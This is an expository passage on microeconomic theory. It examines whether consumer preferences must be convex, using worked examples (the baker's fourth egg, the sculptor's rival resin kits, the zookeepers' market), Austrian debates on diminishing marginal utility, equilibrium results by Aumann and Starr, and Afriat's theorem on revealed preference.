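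The decorator, for example, buys twice as much blue as yellow while blue is cheaper, and switches to the opposite proportions as soon as yellow becomes cheaper. She would make the same switch if her mixture of (6, 3) and (3, 6) gave her 8.9 litres of usable paint instead of 6.75.

Even the jump in demand does not prove that preferences are non-convex. Suppose a colleague accepts any shade between the decorator's two, so that for her (4.5, 4.5) is just as good as (6, 3) or (3, 6). Her preferences are convex, because mixing equally good bundles never makes things worse. Yet whenever the prices differ, she buys exactly what the decorator buys, since she also wants as much of the cheaper colour as the acceptable shades allow. Only at equal prices might she buy something in between. More generally, a theorem by Sydney Afriat shows that convex preferences can explain any finite record of purchases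 that satisfies GARP.

So mixed purchases cannot show that preferences are convex everywhere, and one-sided jumps cannot show that they aren't. Hotelling comes close to saying that the hidden parts don't matter, which is reasonable if the theory is only meant to predict what people buy at fixed prices. But this view gives up the claim that people's preferences are convex, and keeps only the claim that economists can safely treat them as if they were.

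The hidden parts can also matter when prices aren't fixed. In 1950 Samuelson described them as "shrouded in eternal darkness", but made an exception for a buyer whose own purchases push prices up. Suppose that n units of either good cost n³ dollars, so each unit costs more than the last, and that the consumer with u = x² + y² has $54. She can buy (3, 3), with a utility of 18, or about 3.8 units of a single good, with a utility of about 14. She therefore buys both goods, although the same preferences led her to buy only one when prices were fixed.

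Few shoppers push up prices by themselves, but limits on purchases can have the same effect. If a shop sells each customer at most five units of each of two goods, at $1 a unit, a consumer with $10 to spend buys five of each.

Purchase records can also combine the choices of several people. Suppose one member of a household has the utility function 2x² + y² and another has x² + 2y², and each has $10 to spend on goods that cost $1 per unit. The first buys only x and the second only y, so the household's records include ten units of each good. An economist therefore needs to know who made each choice, and what else that person could have bought, before using purchases of many goods as evidence even against a marginal rate of substitution that rises everywhere.

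### Buying one good with convex preferences

The reverse inference fails too. A consumer who buys only one good may have convex preferences. Take the utility function

u = x + 0.01 ln(1 + y),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each unit of x adds 1, however much x she has. A little y adds utility at a rate of 0.01 per unit at first and more slowly after that. To gain a unit of x she would give up y at a rate of 100(1 + y), which falls as she moves along an indifference curve and loses y. Her preferences are strictly convex.

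At equal prices, she still buys only x. If she has $10 and both goods cost $1, (10, 0) has a utility of 10, while (9, 1) has about 9.007. She buys y only if it costs less than a hundredth as much as x. If x costs $1 and y half a cent, she buys one unit of y and spends the rest of her money on x.

Most people buy none of most goods. A supermarket, for example, sells thousands of products that any given customer never buys. This isn't evidence against convexity, because even a small amount of each of these products may be worth less to her than it costs.

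This consumer differs from the monomaniac in how she responds to prices. If y becomes cheap enough, she buys a little of it, and more as the price falls further. The monomaniac with u = x² + y² switches her whole income to y at once. But someone with convex preferences may do that as well, if she regards two brands of sugar as interchangeable and buys whichever is cheaper. The sugar buyer differs from the monomaniac only when the prices are exactly equal, because she is then happy with any combination, while the monomaniac still wants only one good.

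Irving Fisher, in *Mathematical investigations in the theory of value and prices*, describes consumers choosing between two goods, one cheaper than the other. If the prices became equal, he writes, the good that had been cheaper would "go out of use". He adds that a slight change in relative prices would greatly alter what a poor man buys but hardly affect a rich man. Neither the disappearance of a good nor a large response to a small price change is enough by itself to show which way the indifference curves bend.

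### Whether a monomaniac is irrational

The monomaniac argument is about what people do, so it cannot show by itself that a monomaniac would be irrational. If we add the premise that people are rational, then from the fact that they buy many goods it follows that a rational person can do so, but not that she must. We would also need to assume that every rational agent has tastes like ours, and someone who thinks monomaniacs are merely unusual would deny that.

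There is a good case for that view. The consumer with u = x² + y² has complete and transitive preferences and a best choice on every budget, and no trader can use her as a money pump. She also responds to price changes. At equal prices she has two best bundles, and she can toss a coin to choose between them. It is hard to argue that she would be better off with (5, 5) when she ranks it below the bundle she buys.

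She isn't risking much, though her reaction to a one-cent price change may look unbalanced. If the price of x rises to $1.01 and she fails to notice, she gets a utility of 98 instead of 100. If she notices and switches, she gets something she ranks slightly higher, like a person who buys whichever brand of sugar is cheaper.

The best case against a consumer who buys only one good is that most goods are means to something else. People want food and heating because they want to stay alive and comfortable, and for that they need some of each. Someone with those aims who spends everything on food and then freezes has made a mistake by her own standards. This is a serious criticism, but it relies on facts about food, heating and the human body, and on her having the usual aims. It would not apply to a holidaymaker who would rather not split two weeks between the sea and the mountains.

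A consumer with convex preferences can also buy only one good. If x is food and y is heating, a consumer with u = x + 0.01 ln(1 + y) spends everything on food at equal prices and freezes. The criticism applies to her as much as to the consumer without convex preferences, so the lack of convexity is not what makes the choice wrong.

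## The objection from complementary goods and the choice of units

Food and heating are complementary goods, because for most people some of each is worth more than a lot of either. Complementarity raises three objections that are easy to confuse. First, pairs of goods such as left and right shoes can raise each other's marginal utility, but this is compatible with convexity. Second, units of a single good can be useful only together, as when a cake takes four eggs, and this threatens the law of diminishing marginal utility. Third, an agent may have two sets of complementary goods but be able to use only one set, which is the clearest counterexample to convexity.

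### Goods that work together

Suppose someone cares only about how many complete pairs of shoes she has, so that x left shoes and y right shoes have a utility of min{x, y}. If she has two of each, a third left shoe adds no utility, but if she already has a third right shoe, the third left shoe completes a pair. More right shoes can therefore raise the marginal utility of left ones.

Someone who wants shoes only in pairs still has convex preferences. Four left shoes and two right ones make two pairs, and so do two left and four right. The bundle halfway between these has three of each, which make three pairs. When goods are used together, balanced bundles tend to be better than lopsided ones, as convexity requires.

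The function u = xy is a milder case, in which substitutability diminishes although marginal utility does not. As the agent moves along an indifference curve towards more x, it has less y to use with each unit of x, and more x to use with each remaining unit of y. Both changes reduce the amount of y it would give up for another unit of x. So the rate of substitution falls because the goods are complementary. This is a problem for anyone who bases convexity on diminishing marginal utility, but not for convexity itself.

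Hicks thought it was a mistake to define complementary goods by their effect on each other's marginal utility, because that effect depends on how we number the agent's ranking. The functions xy, ln x + ln y and −1/(xy) give the same ranking of all bundles that contain both goods. But more y raises the marginal utility of x in the first, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third. McCulloch (1977), in *The Austrian Theory of the Marginal Use and of Ordinal Marginal Utility*, replies that the definition makes sense if marginal utility means the place of a want on the agent's scale of wants, rather than a difference between two numbers. The shoe example doesn't depend on this reply, because however we number the ranking, a third left shoe has value if there is a spare right shoe and none otherwise.

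### The fourth egg

A baker needs four eggs for a cake. With fewer, he can only boil them. Suppose that, however much money he has, he would pay at most 50 cents for one egg, 90 cents for two, $1.20 for three and $5 for four. The third egg is worth 30 cents to him and the fourth is worth $3.80. These are amounts of money he would give up, so renumbering his utility does not change them.

Rising marginal utility doesn't always violate convexity, as the function x²y² showed earlier, but it does in this case. The baker is indifferent between four eggs and $5. An equal mixture of the two, two eggs and $2.50, is worth only $3.40 to him. He therefore ranks the mixture below both original bundles, and there is nothing odd about that ranking.

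Economists of the Austrian school, which began with Carl Menger, nevertheless hold that marginal utility must diminish for anyone who acts. If they are right, the baker's fourth egg can't be a real exception.

### Deriving the law from action

Ludwig von Mises gives the best-known argument for this view in the Mises Institute's edition of *Human Action*. Suppose an agent has n interchangeable units of a good and uses them for the most urgent wants they can satisfy. If it lost one unit, it would give up the least urgent of these uses, so the value of a unit is the value of that use. With a larger supply, the agent can also satisfy even less urgent wants, so the value of a unit falls.

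McCulloch quotes Menger's example of a farmer with more than two hundred bushels of wheat. The farmer uses some to keep his family alive, some to keep them healthy and some as seed. After that he makes beer and whiskey, fattens his cattle and feeds his pets. If he lost a few bushels, the pets would go without, whether or not he was tired of bread. Mises insists that the law does not depend on people becoming satiated and holds that it is "already implied in the category of action". Mises Daily's *What Can the Law of Diminishing Marginal Utility Teach Us?* (2011) repeats the claim and calls the law "irrefutably true".

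Mises also argues that satisfaction must come in stages, because if a single action could remove all of someone's dissatisfaction, she would have no reason to act again. But this wouldn't show that each stage matters less than the one before, since the baker's satisfaction comes in four stages and the last is the largest.

The main argument also has a gap, which McCulloch identifies. Suppose a unit can satisfy any one of three wants, a, b and c, and the agent ranks a above b and b above c. It does not follow that an agent with two units will satisfy a and b. To draw that conclusion, we need to know how the agent ranks sets of wants. We also need to assume what McCulloch calls additivity, that the ranking of two sets does not depend on the wants they have in common.

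For example, a man can use a log as a stool, as the left post of a goal or as the right post. If he has one log, he makes a stool, because a single goalpost is no use to him. If he has two, he makes a goal. He ranks the stool above the right post alone, but ranks the two posts together above the stool and the left post together, so additivity fails. If we instead treat the goal as a single want that takes two logs, the argument fails for another reason, because it assumes that each want takes one unit.

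McCulloch accepts that wants of this kind are exceptions. One unit might satisfy a minor want, and two units a much more important want that one unit can't even partly satisfy. The second unit is then worth more than the first. He also hopes to derive convexity, which Hicks and Allen had only assumed, from the Austrian theory. The indifference curves have the usual shape in each of his worked examples, which cover independent, rival and complementary goods. But he offers the general result as a conjecture, and limits it to cases in which each good has "a single quantity in which it enters into the consumption technology". The conjecture therefore doesn't cover a cook who can boil one egg or bake with four.

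Mises knew of such cases. A man with 100 logs can build a cabin, which protects him from rain better than a raincoat does. With fewer, he can only make a berth to keep him off the damp ground. With 95 logs, he would give up his raincoat for five more, but with ten, he would not give it up for another ten. Similarly, someone with $100 in savings may refuse a job that pays $200. If he had $2,000 and badly wanted something that costs $2,100, he would do the same job for $100.

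Mises replies that the law is about the services a man expects from his logs, not about the logs themselves. This avoids the counterexample but makes the law trivial, because services listed from most to least urgent will of course diminish in importance down the list. In Mises's example, a man with more logs values another log more, which contradicts the interesting claim that he would value it less.

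### Counting eggs in fours

Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, answers the cake example in the Mises Institute's *Praxeology and Economics*, an appendix to his book *Man, Economy, and State*. He argues that a good is a supply of equally serviceable units, not a physical material. The fourth egg makes a cake possible and the first does not, so he concludes that they are not units of the same supply and the law doesn't apply to them. To treat the eggs as units of one good, we would have to count each set of four as a unit.

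Counting eggs in sets is natural for someone who uses them only for cakes. The first set makes a cake for tonight, the second a cake for the neighbours, and the third a cake for the freezer, so each set is worth less than the last.

But Rothbard's reason for rejecting single eggs as units seems mistaken. If the baker drops one of his four eggs on the way home, he loses the cake whichever egg it was. Mises himself describes a supply as made up of parts that can all replace each other and that are equally valuable when the owner has to give one up. The four eggs fit this description. The fourth egg is more valuable because the baker already has three, and the law was supposed to describe how the value of a unit depends on how many the agent has.

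Elsewhere Rothbard counts eggs singly. In the Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, his typical value scale ranks a second egg below the first, a third below the second, and so on. He adds that we can equally well discuss the marginal utility of a carton. Either unit is legitimate, but if we switch units only when the first one gives a result that contradicts the law, no result can count against it.

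Someone with several uses for eggs may have no single natural unit for counting them. Wysocki (2021), in *The problem of indifference and homogeneity in Austrian economics*, imagines a person with three eggs who could throw one at an enemy's window, scramble two or make an omelette with all three. Wysocki asks how many economic goods this person has, but leaves the question open. Counting every combination gives three single eggs, three pairs and one set of three, or seven goods in all, though the person cannot use all seven.

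### Nozick's challenge

Another problem is what makes two units interchangeable. Many Austrians hold that every choice reveals a strict preference. Rothbard wrote that indifference "can never be demonstrated by action". The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that the law of marginal utility needs indifference. In *On Austrian methodology* (1977), as quoted by Wysocki, Nozick argues that two things belong to the same commodity only if people are indifferent between them, and that the law cannot be stated without the idea of an interchangeable unit. Hudík, in *A Note on Nozick's Problem* (2011), agrees that we cannot define a stock of a commodity without referring to indifference.

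The standard example is a man who owns 100 pounds of butter and sells the 72nd. If his choice shows that he would rather part with that pound than any other, the pounds were not interchangeable, and he never had 100 units of one good. Walter Block answered that the pounds were interchangeable until the man chose, and that the choice turned them into two goods, the pound he sold and the 99 he kept. Wysocki objects that this cannot explain the choice. If all the pounds were equally useful, the man had no reason to prefer selling the 72nd, and if they were not, they were never units of the same good.

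Hans-Hermann Hoppe gives a better answer in *Two Notes on Preference and Indifference* (Mises Institute). What someone chooses depends on the description under which she acts. A man walking to Hyde Park may also be moving towards Patagonia, but he isn't choosing to do so. Similarly, the seller chooses to exchange a pound of butter for money, and it happens to be the 72nd. Hoppe suggests a test: if the seller is indifferent between the pounds, he will let the buyer pick one. This answer keeps the Austrian view that choices reveal strict preferences, but it also relies on Nozick's point that the theory needs indifference to define a unit.

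Wysocki builds on Hoppe's answer and explains why it matters for the law of diminishing marginal utility. Suppose an Austrian defined units of the same good as units that obey this law. The law would then be the tautology that if each further unit is worth less than the one before, each further unit is worth less than the one before. To avoid this, we need to identify the units without using the law. Wysocki proposes that units belong to the same good if the agent believes that they would serve its ends equally well, and so doesn't mind which one it uses.

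He then states the law as a claim about what would happen if the supply were smaller, with the agent's ends and their ranking held fixed. Suppose a man has three eggs and three uses for them. He most wants to throw one at his enemy's window, then to eat one hard-boiled, then to eat one soft-boiled. If he lost an egg, he would give up the soft-boiled one. If he had only two and lost one, he would give up the hard-boiled one, so an egg is worth more to him when he has two than when he has three.

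This seems a good reply to Nozick, but it makes the baker's fourth egg a genuine counterexample. The baker doesn't mind which egg he uses, so by Wysocki's definition the four eggs are units of the same good. Yet the fourth is worth more than the third. Wysocki avoids this difficulty in his own example by assuming, "for the sake of simplicity", that no end requires two or three eggs together, but his version of the law is false without that assumption.

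Posvanc (2024), in *The law of diminishing marginal utility as law of mental order-ness*, objects that a law must also describe what actually happens, while Wysocki's law describes only what would happen if the supply were different. This objection isn't strong, because "salt dissolves in water" also implies something about salt that nobody has put in water, and we can check Wysocki's claim whenever someone loses an egg and his ends stay the same.

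Posvanc would apply the law to the agent's whole situation rather than to units of a good. On his account, people compare the collection of goods they have with the one they want, and act to narrow the gap. For someone who wants an evening in the pub with friends, the first beer narrows the gap a lot, and the second and third narrow it less. This avoids having to decide whether the beers are identical. But the account doesn't guarantee that each step narrows the gap by less than the one before. If the baker wants a cake, the first three eggs narrow the gap only slightly, and the fourth nearly closes it. We could measure the gap so that every egg counts for less than the last, but then we would be choosing the measure to fit the law.

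In *Rejoinder to Block on indifference*, Wysocki argues that Block still cannot make sense of the law, and Block (2024) defends his position. The cake remains a problem whoever is right about indifference, because the baker can be indifferent between his eggs and still value the fourth more than the third.

### Whether a change of units saves the law

Rothbard's defenders could choose the unit from the recipe, without first asking what the baker would pay. The law would then predict that a second set of four eggs is worth less to him than the first. But this kind of prediction could be false. If he is making a wedding cake with three tiers, each taking four eggs, the third set may be worth more than the second because it lets him complete the order. We could then make twelve eggs the unit. But if we may enlarge the unit every time marginal utility rises, no valuation by the baker could count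 against the law, just as no choices could count against acyclicity if we may always redescribe the options.

The law restated for sets of four also does not apply to single eggs. But a shop may sell eggs singly, and an economist may want to know what a baker who already has three would pay for a fourth. Convexity covers such exchanges too, so even if the restated law were true, it would give no reason to think that the baker's preferences over eggs and money are convex.

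A weaker version of the law still holds. If every want takes exactly one unit, and additivity holds, then an agent that makes the best use of its units will gain less from each further one. This theorem needs no assumption about satiation. Menger's farmer may come close to meeting its conditions, though McCulloch notes that even the farmer can't use wheat to keep his family healthy without first using some to keep them alive. But whether an agent meets the conditions depends on recipes, tools and tastes. We can't deduce it from the concept of action, because the baker acts as purposefully as the farmer.

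### Rival sets of goods

A sculptor casts figures in a resin that sets only when she adds an equal amount of hardener. Two brands are available, red and blue, and neither brand's resin works with the other's hardener. She wants to make one figure, as large as possible, and it has to be all one brand. If she has a litres of red resin, b of red hardener, c of blue resin and d of blue hardener, her utility is

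u = max{min(a, b), min(c, d)}.

A litre of each red ingredient gives her a utility of 1, and so does a litre of each blue ingredient. The average of these two bundles is half a litre of every ingredient, from which she can make only a half-size figure, with a utility of 0.5. She ranks the average below both bundles, so her preferences are not convex.

Convexity fails here because she can use only one of the kits. Complementarity alone would not make it fail. If she were happy to make two figures and cared only about their total size, her utility would be min(a, b) + min(c, d). The ingredients would be just as complementary, but half a litre of each would have a utility of 1, and her preferences would be convex. The decorator who needed a single shade of green was in the same position, except that her two recipes used the same two paints.

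Like the monomaniac, the sculptor has complete and transitive preferences, but hers are easier to understand as reasonable because a complete kit makes a bigger figure than halves of two different kits. She is therefore a better counterexample to the claim that rationality requires convex preferences, though her case doesn't show how many real consumers resemble her.

Rothbard's method does not help here. Suppose we count complete kits instead of separate ingredients. With p red kits and q blue ones, her utility is max{p, q}. Two kits of the same brand have a utility of 2, but one of each has a utility of only 1. Marginal utility can also rise. If she already has one blue kit, the first red kit adds nothing and the second adds 1. If she has ten blue kits, the first ten red ones add nothing. A unit large enough to hide this would have to grow with her stock of the other brand.

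We could go further and describe each bundle only by the size of the figure she can make from it. There would then be one good, and she would always want more of it. Her preferences would automatically be convex, because the average of two sizes is never smaller than the smaller one. But this description leaves out how much resin she would give up for hardener, or how much of one brand for the other, which are the exchanges that diminishing marginal substitutability was meant to describe.

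## Other grounds for assuming convex preferences

The sculptor has a good reason to rank a mixture of two kits below either kit. A defender of convexity could still reply that her reasoning is flawed or that her situation is unusual. Economists could also say that their models of markets need convexity to work, even if some people's preferences are not convex.

### Convexity as consistency between criteria

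In its usual form, convexity applies only to options that can be mixed, which leaves out job candidates. Richter and Rubinstein (2019), in *Convex preferences*, define it without mixtures. They suppose that an agent has several criteria in mind, each of which ranks all the options, possibly with ties. The agent's preferences are convex with respect to those criteria if the following holds for any two options a and b:

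Suppose that for each criterion, there is an option that is no better than b by that criterion and that the agent considers at least as good as a. Then the agent considers b at least as good as a.

The option can be different for each criterion, and it can be a itself.

Suppose a university department scores three candidates out of ten for research and teaching. Ann gets 9 for research and 2 for teaching, Bea gets 5 for both, and Cal gets 2 for research and 9 for teaching. One member of the hiring committee adds up the scores, so he ranks Ann and Cal equally, with 11 each, and Bea last, with 10. A colleague could argue that he should consider Bea at least as good as Ann, because on each criterion someone is worse than Bea whom he considers at least as good as Ann. On research that person is Cal, whom he ranks equally with Ann, and on teaching it is Ann, who is as good as herself.

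For these three candidates, the condition requires only that Bea be at least as good as the worse of Ann and Cal, much as ordinary convexity requires of a mixture. A member who cares only about research meets it, because she ranks Bea above Cal. A member who judges each candidate by the lower of the two scores also meets it, because she puts Bea first. Richter and Rubinstein prove that, with finitely many options and no indifference, an agent's preferences meet the condition exactly when they could come from judging each option by its lowest score. The scores on each criterion can be any numbers that preserve that criterion's order.

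Ordinary convexity is a special case, at least for continuous preferences. The criteria in this case are all the ways of scoring a bundle by multiplying the amount of each good by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Any such criterion scores a mixture of two bundles at least as high as one of the two, so one of the original bundles can always serve as Ann and Cal do in the argument for Bea.

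Whether the argument works therefore depends on which criteria are on the list. If the committee member counted the total score as a third criterion, his colleague's argument would fail, because he considers nobody with a total of 10 or less as good as Ann. Richter and Rubinstein note that each criterion on the list satisfies the condition. An agent can therefore always satisfy it by listing its own overall ranking as a criterion, and then the condition rules out nothing. Redescribing options to remove a cycle raises the same difficulty. To avoid it, we need an independent way to identify an agent's criteria.

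### Whether a rational agent must accept the argument

Richter and Rubinstein find their condition "compelling for its own sake". The condition is convincing if strength on one criterion cannot make up for weakness on another. If the new lecturer must both run a laboratory and teach the first-year course, the department has good reason to worry about each candidate's lower score.

But people often let an option's strengths make up for its weaknesses, and it is hard to see why adding up scores should be irrational. The condition is very restrictive when there are only two criteria. Richter and Rubinstein show that if an agent's preferences are continuous and it prefers options that are better on both criteria, its indifference curves can only be vertical, horizontal or right-angled. That excludes any weighted sum that gives weight to both scores. They also mention that the Borda rule, a voting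 method that adds up points for each option's place in the voters' rankings, need not satisfy the condition.

An equally natural argument supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose the department will let the new lecturer either do research or teach, whichever she does better. It should judge candidates by their higher score and prefer Ann to Bea. This case fits a pattern of argument that Richter and Rubinstein describe. Ann is a better researcher than Bea, Cal is a better teacher than Bea, and you think Cal is not a better candidate than Ann, so you should consider Ann at least as good as Bea. The sculptor reasons like this if her criteria are the size of the red figure and the size of the blue figure she could make.

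Richter and Rubinstein call both arguments "sound", but a rational agent can't be required to accept both in every case. Suppose a fourth candidate, Dee, gets 6 for both research and teaching, and someone ranks Ann and Cal equally. The original argument implies that Bea and Dee rank at least as high as Ann, and the reversed argument implies that they rank no higher. If she accepts both, she has to rank all four equally, although Dee is better than Bea at both research and teaching. Richter and Rubinstein say that the original argument gives reasons for choosing an option while the reversed one gives reasons for not choosing one, but this distinction doesn't determine which argument she should follow when they conflict.

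That should depend on what she wants the lecturer for. So this defence of convexity supports at most a norm for agents whose aims make an option's weakest feature decisive. The sculptor has no such aim, and she can reject the argument without misusing the word "prefer" or failing to have preferences.

### Needs, thresholds and uncertain quality

In *Why (and When) are Preferences Convex?*, Smith and Tasnádi (2009) work out when convex preferences would serve a given aim. In their model, a consumer chooses amounts of two goods without knowing their quality, and cares only whether she gets enough of that quality.

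For example, suppose that two foods contain a vitamin. A unit of either food may contain any amount from 0 to 1 milligram, with all amounts equally likely. Units of the same food all contain the same amount, but the amount in one food tells her nothing about the amount in the other. She needs k milligrams and has no use for more. If Cₓ and Cᵧ are the unknown amounts per unit, her utility for x units of one food and y of the other is the probability

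U(x, y) = P(Cₓx + Cᵧy ≥ k).

She has $10, and each food costs $1 a unit. However she divides her money, she will get 5 milligrams on average. If she needs 2 milligrams, buying five units of each food gives her a 92% chance of getting enough, while buying ten units of one food gives her an 80% chance. But if she needs 8 milligrams, buying five of each gives her an 8% chance, while buying ten of one gives her a 20% chance.

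Dividing her money between the foods makes very low totals less likely, because both foods would have to be poor at once, but also makes very high totals less likely. Dividing it helps if the average total is more than she needs and hurts if it is less. If she needs exactly 5 milligrams, her chance of getting enough is 50% however she spends the $10.

One consumer with a fixed need, say 5 milligrams, can behave in both ways. With $8 to spend, she does best to buy only one food, which gives her a 37.5% chance of getting enough, compared with 28% if she buys equal amounts of each. With $12, buying equal amounts gives her a 65% chance and buying a single food gives her 58%. Her indifference curves bow outward among small bundles and towards the origin among large ones, so her preferences as a whole are not convex, even though she consistently pursues one sensible aim.

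Smith and Tasnádi prove that this sudden switch happens for a wider class of probability distributions, as long as the two goods have the same price and the same symmetric distribution of quality. They also give examples in which the switch does not happen. In one, high concentrations are more likely than low ones, and the best purchase moves gradually from equal amounts of both goods to only one as the need rises.

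Economists have long known that risk-averse investors should hold a varied portfolio, but that result assumes risk aversion. In Smith and Tasnádi's model, whether the consumer seeks or avoids variety depends on how much she needs and how much she can afford. She could be faulted only for choosing badly for her aim, as she would if she had $8 and bought both foods.

Smith and Tasnádi also suggest that natural selection gave people preferences suited to thresholds of this kind, such as the amount of a nutrient that prevents illness. They use this to explain, for example, why parents in rich countries, where success takes more education, may have fewer children to spend more on each, and why firms close to bankruptcy may take large gambles. These explanations are suggestive, but each has plausible rivals, and Smith and Tasnádi leave anthropologists to check the assumptions they make about the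 environment in which people evolved.

Their account therefore treats convexity as an empirical hypothesis that applies only in some circumstances. This is better than assuming convexity everywhere, because it helps us see where to look for exceptions. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2025) develops tests for the separate question of whether people's choices fit convex preferences.

### Convexity and market equilibrium

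Smith and Tasnádi quote the textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, which justifies convexity partly on the grounds that economic theory would be "in serious difficulty" if people had no real taste for variety. Much of the difficulty would concern competitive equilibrium, which consists of prices and an allocation of goods such that total demand for each good equals total supply and each trader has the best bundle she can afford. Economists usually use a fixed-point theorem, like the one behind Sonnenschein's result about cyclic preferences, to prove that such an equilibrium exists.

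Such proofs require that demand not jump as prices change. If a consumer's preferences are continuous and strictly convex, she has one best bundle on each budget, and it changes gradually with prices. If they are only convex, she may have several best bundles, but every mixture of them is also best, so the set of best bundles has no gaps.

In a standard example of a gap, a zookeeper can afford either a lion or an eagle, which cost the same. He would be equally happy with either, but he has no use for half of each. So his preferences are not convex, and he has two best choices with no other best choice between them.

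To see how this can prevent an equilibrium, suppose that zookeepers trade the right to display animals by the month. Each of three zookeepers starts with six months of a lion and six months of an eagle, and wants as many months as possible of a single kind of animal. If one kind is cheaper, all three want only that kind. If the prices are equal, each wants twelve months of one or the other, so the total demand for lions is 0, 12, 24 or 36 months. The supply is 18 months, so no prices make demand equal supply. *Existence of Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1964) describes such failures as well known and easy to establish.

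A fourth zookeeper would solve the problem, because two could then take lions and two eagles. With 1,001 zookeepers there is again no exact equilibrium, but it hardly matters, because at equal prices 500 can have lions all year, 500 can have eagles all year, and only one has to accept six months of each.

The mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman proved a general result of this kind. If certain prices would balance the market when consumers accept mixtures of their best bundles, the number of consumers who actually have to accept a mixture is at most the number of different goods, however many consumers there are. The economist Ross Starr published the result in 1969. He considered an economy in which everyone's preferences had been made convex by filling in the gaps, and showed that the equilibrium prices of that economy come close to balancing supply and demand in the real one. The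 remaining mismatch is limited by the size of the gaps in individual demand, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of consumers, so the average mismatch per consumer shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

Aumann removed this remaining mismatch by modeling traders as points on a line, so numerous that no single one affects the total. Physicists idealize similarly when they treat a fluid as continuous although it consists of molecules. In such a market, exactly half the zookeepers can choose lions at equal prices, so demand equals supply. Aumann proved that such a market has an equilibrium even if preferences are not convex.

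His companion paper, *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964), proves that the allocations in these equilibria are exactly those that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. The proof does not assume that preferences are convex, complete or transitive, but it does not show that any such allocations exist. Aumann's proof that an equilibrium exists does assume completeness and transitivity. Schmeidler's *Competitive Equilibria in Markets with a Continuum of Traders and Incomplete Preferences* (1969) extended it to traders who cannot rank every pair of bundles.

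Having many traders does not always make up for non-convex preferences. Aumann says that his model is inappropriate if some traders are big enough to matter individually, and gives General Motors as an example. Models that count the same good at different dates as different goods can also have infinitely many goods, and Podczeck (1997) points out that a continuum of traders then no longer guarantees that total demand is free of gaps. He restores the result by assuming that there are many traders of every type.

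Convexity is a modelling convention when economists assume it to prove that an equilibrium exists, and the proof is not evidence about anyone's preferences. The results about large markets show that an economist studying thousands of zookeepers usually doesn't need to know whether each would accept half a lion and half an eagle, but they don't show that any of them would. If there are only three zookeepers, the economist needs to know because whether the market has an equilibrium can depend on it.

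## What purchases can and cannot refute

Economists can often do without assuming convexity in large markets, but whether people's preferences are convex and free of cycles is still a factual question. The usual evidence is what people buy. Purchases at fixed prices can show that a consumer's choices don't follow any single consistent ranking, but they can't separately show that her ranking isn't convex. Choices from other kinds of menu can show this.

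### Cycles in a record of purchases

A consumer who buys one bundle when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the one she buys. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) distinguish two cases in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. If the other bundle would have cost the same, she may be indifferent between them. If it would have cost less, and she prefers more to less, she reveals a strict preference for the bundle she bought, because she could have bought the cheaper one with a little more of everything.

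The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of revealed preference in which at least one preference is strict. Suppose x costs $2 a unit and y costs $1, and a consumer spends $9 on 4 units of x and 1 of y, or (4, 1), when she could have bought (1, 4) for $6. Later x costs $1 and y costs $2, and she spends $9 on (1, 4) when she could have bought (4, 1) for $6. Her purchases violate GARP. No utility function that increases with both goods can explain them, because it would have to give each bundle a higher utility than the other.

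Violations can also involve longer chains. Suppose that a consumer makes the following three purchases of three goods.

| Prices | Cost of A = (2, 1, 0) | Cost of B = (0, 2, 1) | Cost of C = (1, 0, 2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3) | $7 | $5 | $9 | A |
| (3, 3, 1) | $9 | $7 | $5 | B |
| (1, 3, 3) | $5 | $9 | $7 | C |

A consumer buys A when B is cheaper, B when C is cheaper, and C when A is cheaper. Together these purchases violate GARP, but no two of them conflict, because when she bought B, for example, she could not have afforded A.

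### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who always buys the affordable bundle with the highest utility satisfies GARP, provided her utility function increases with every good. Afriat's theorem of 1967 is the converse. If a finite record of a consumer's purchases at fixed prices satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave utility function that increases with every good gives each bundle she bought the highest utility among those she could afford.

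The proof constructs such a function in two steps. The first step is to find two numbers for each purchase t: a utility uₜ for the bundle and a positive number λₜ for the value of an extra dollar at that time. For any two purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy the Afriat inequality

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

If bundle s would have cost $2 more than the purchased bundle t, s can be better than t by at most the value of two dollars. If s would have cost $2 less, it must be worse by at least that much.

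No numbers satisfy these inequalities for the purchases of (4, 1) and (1, 4). At the prices paid for either bundle, the other would have cost $3 less, so each would need a lower utility than the other. Afriat showed that suitable numbers exist whenever a record satisfies GARP, and linear programming can find them.

In an example from Polisson and Renou (2016), *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, a consumer buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). The bundles can have utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0, with an extra dollar worth 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 respectively.

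In the second step, we use each purchase to estimate the utility of every other bundle. The estimate is the utility of the bundle she bought, plus the value of a dollar times the extra amount that the other bundle would have cost. In the example, the three estimates for a bundle (x, y) are

- 3/4 + (x + 2y − 6)/8,
- 1/2 + (2x + 2y − 8)/4,
- and (2x + y − 5)/2.

Afriat's utility function assigns each bundle the lowest of its estimates. The estimates for (3, 1) are 0.625, 0.5 and 1, so its utility is 0.5.

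This function explains the purchases. The Afriat inequalities ensure that the lowest estimate for a bundle she bought is the one from its own purchase, so its utility is uₜ. Any other bundle she could have afforded then would have cost no more, so its estimate from that purchase is at most uₜ, and so is its lowest estimate. Each estimate is linear and increases with both goods, so the lowest of them is concave and also increases with both goods.

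### Why fixed prices cannot expose a failure of convexity

Afriat's theorem implies that if any increasing utility function explains a finite record of purchases at fixed prices, a concave one does too. Preferences with a concave utility function are convex. So a record can refute the claim that a consumer's purchases reveal no cycle, but a record that reveals no cycle cannot refute convexity.

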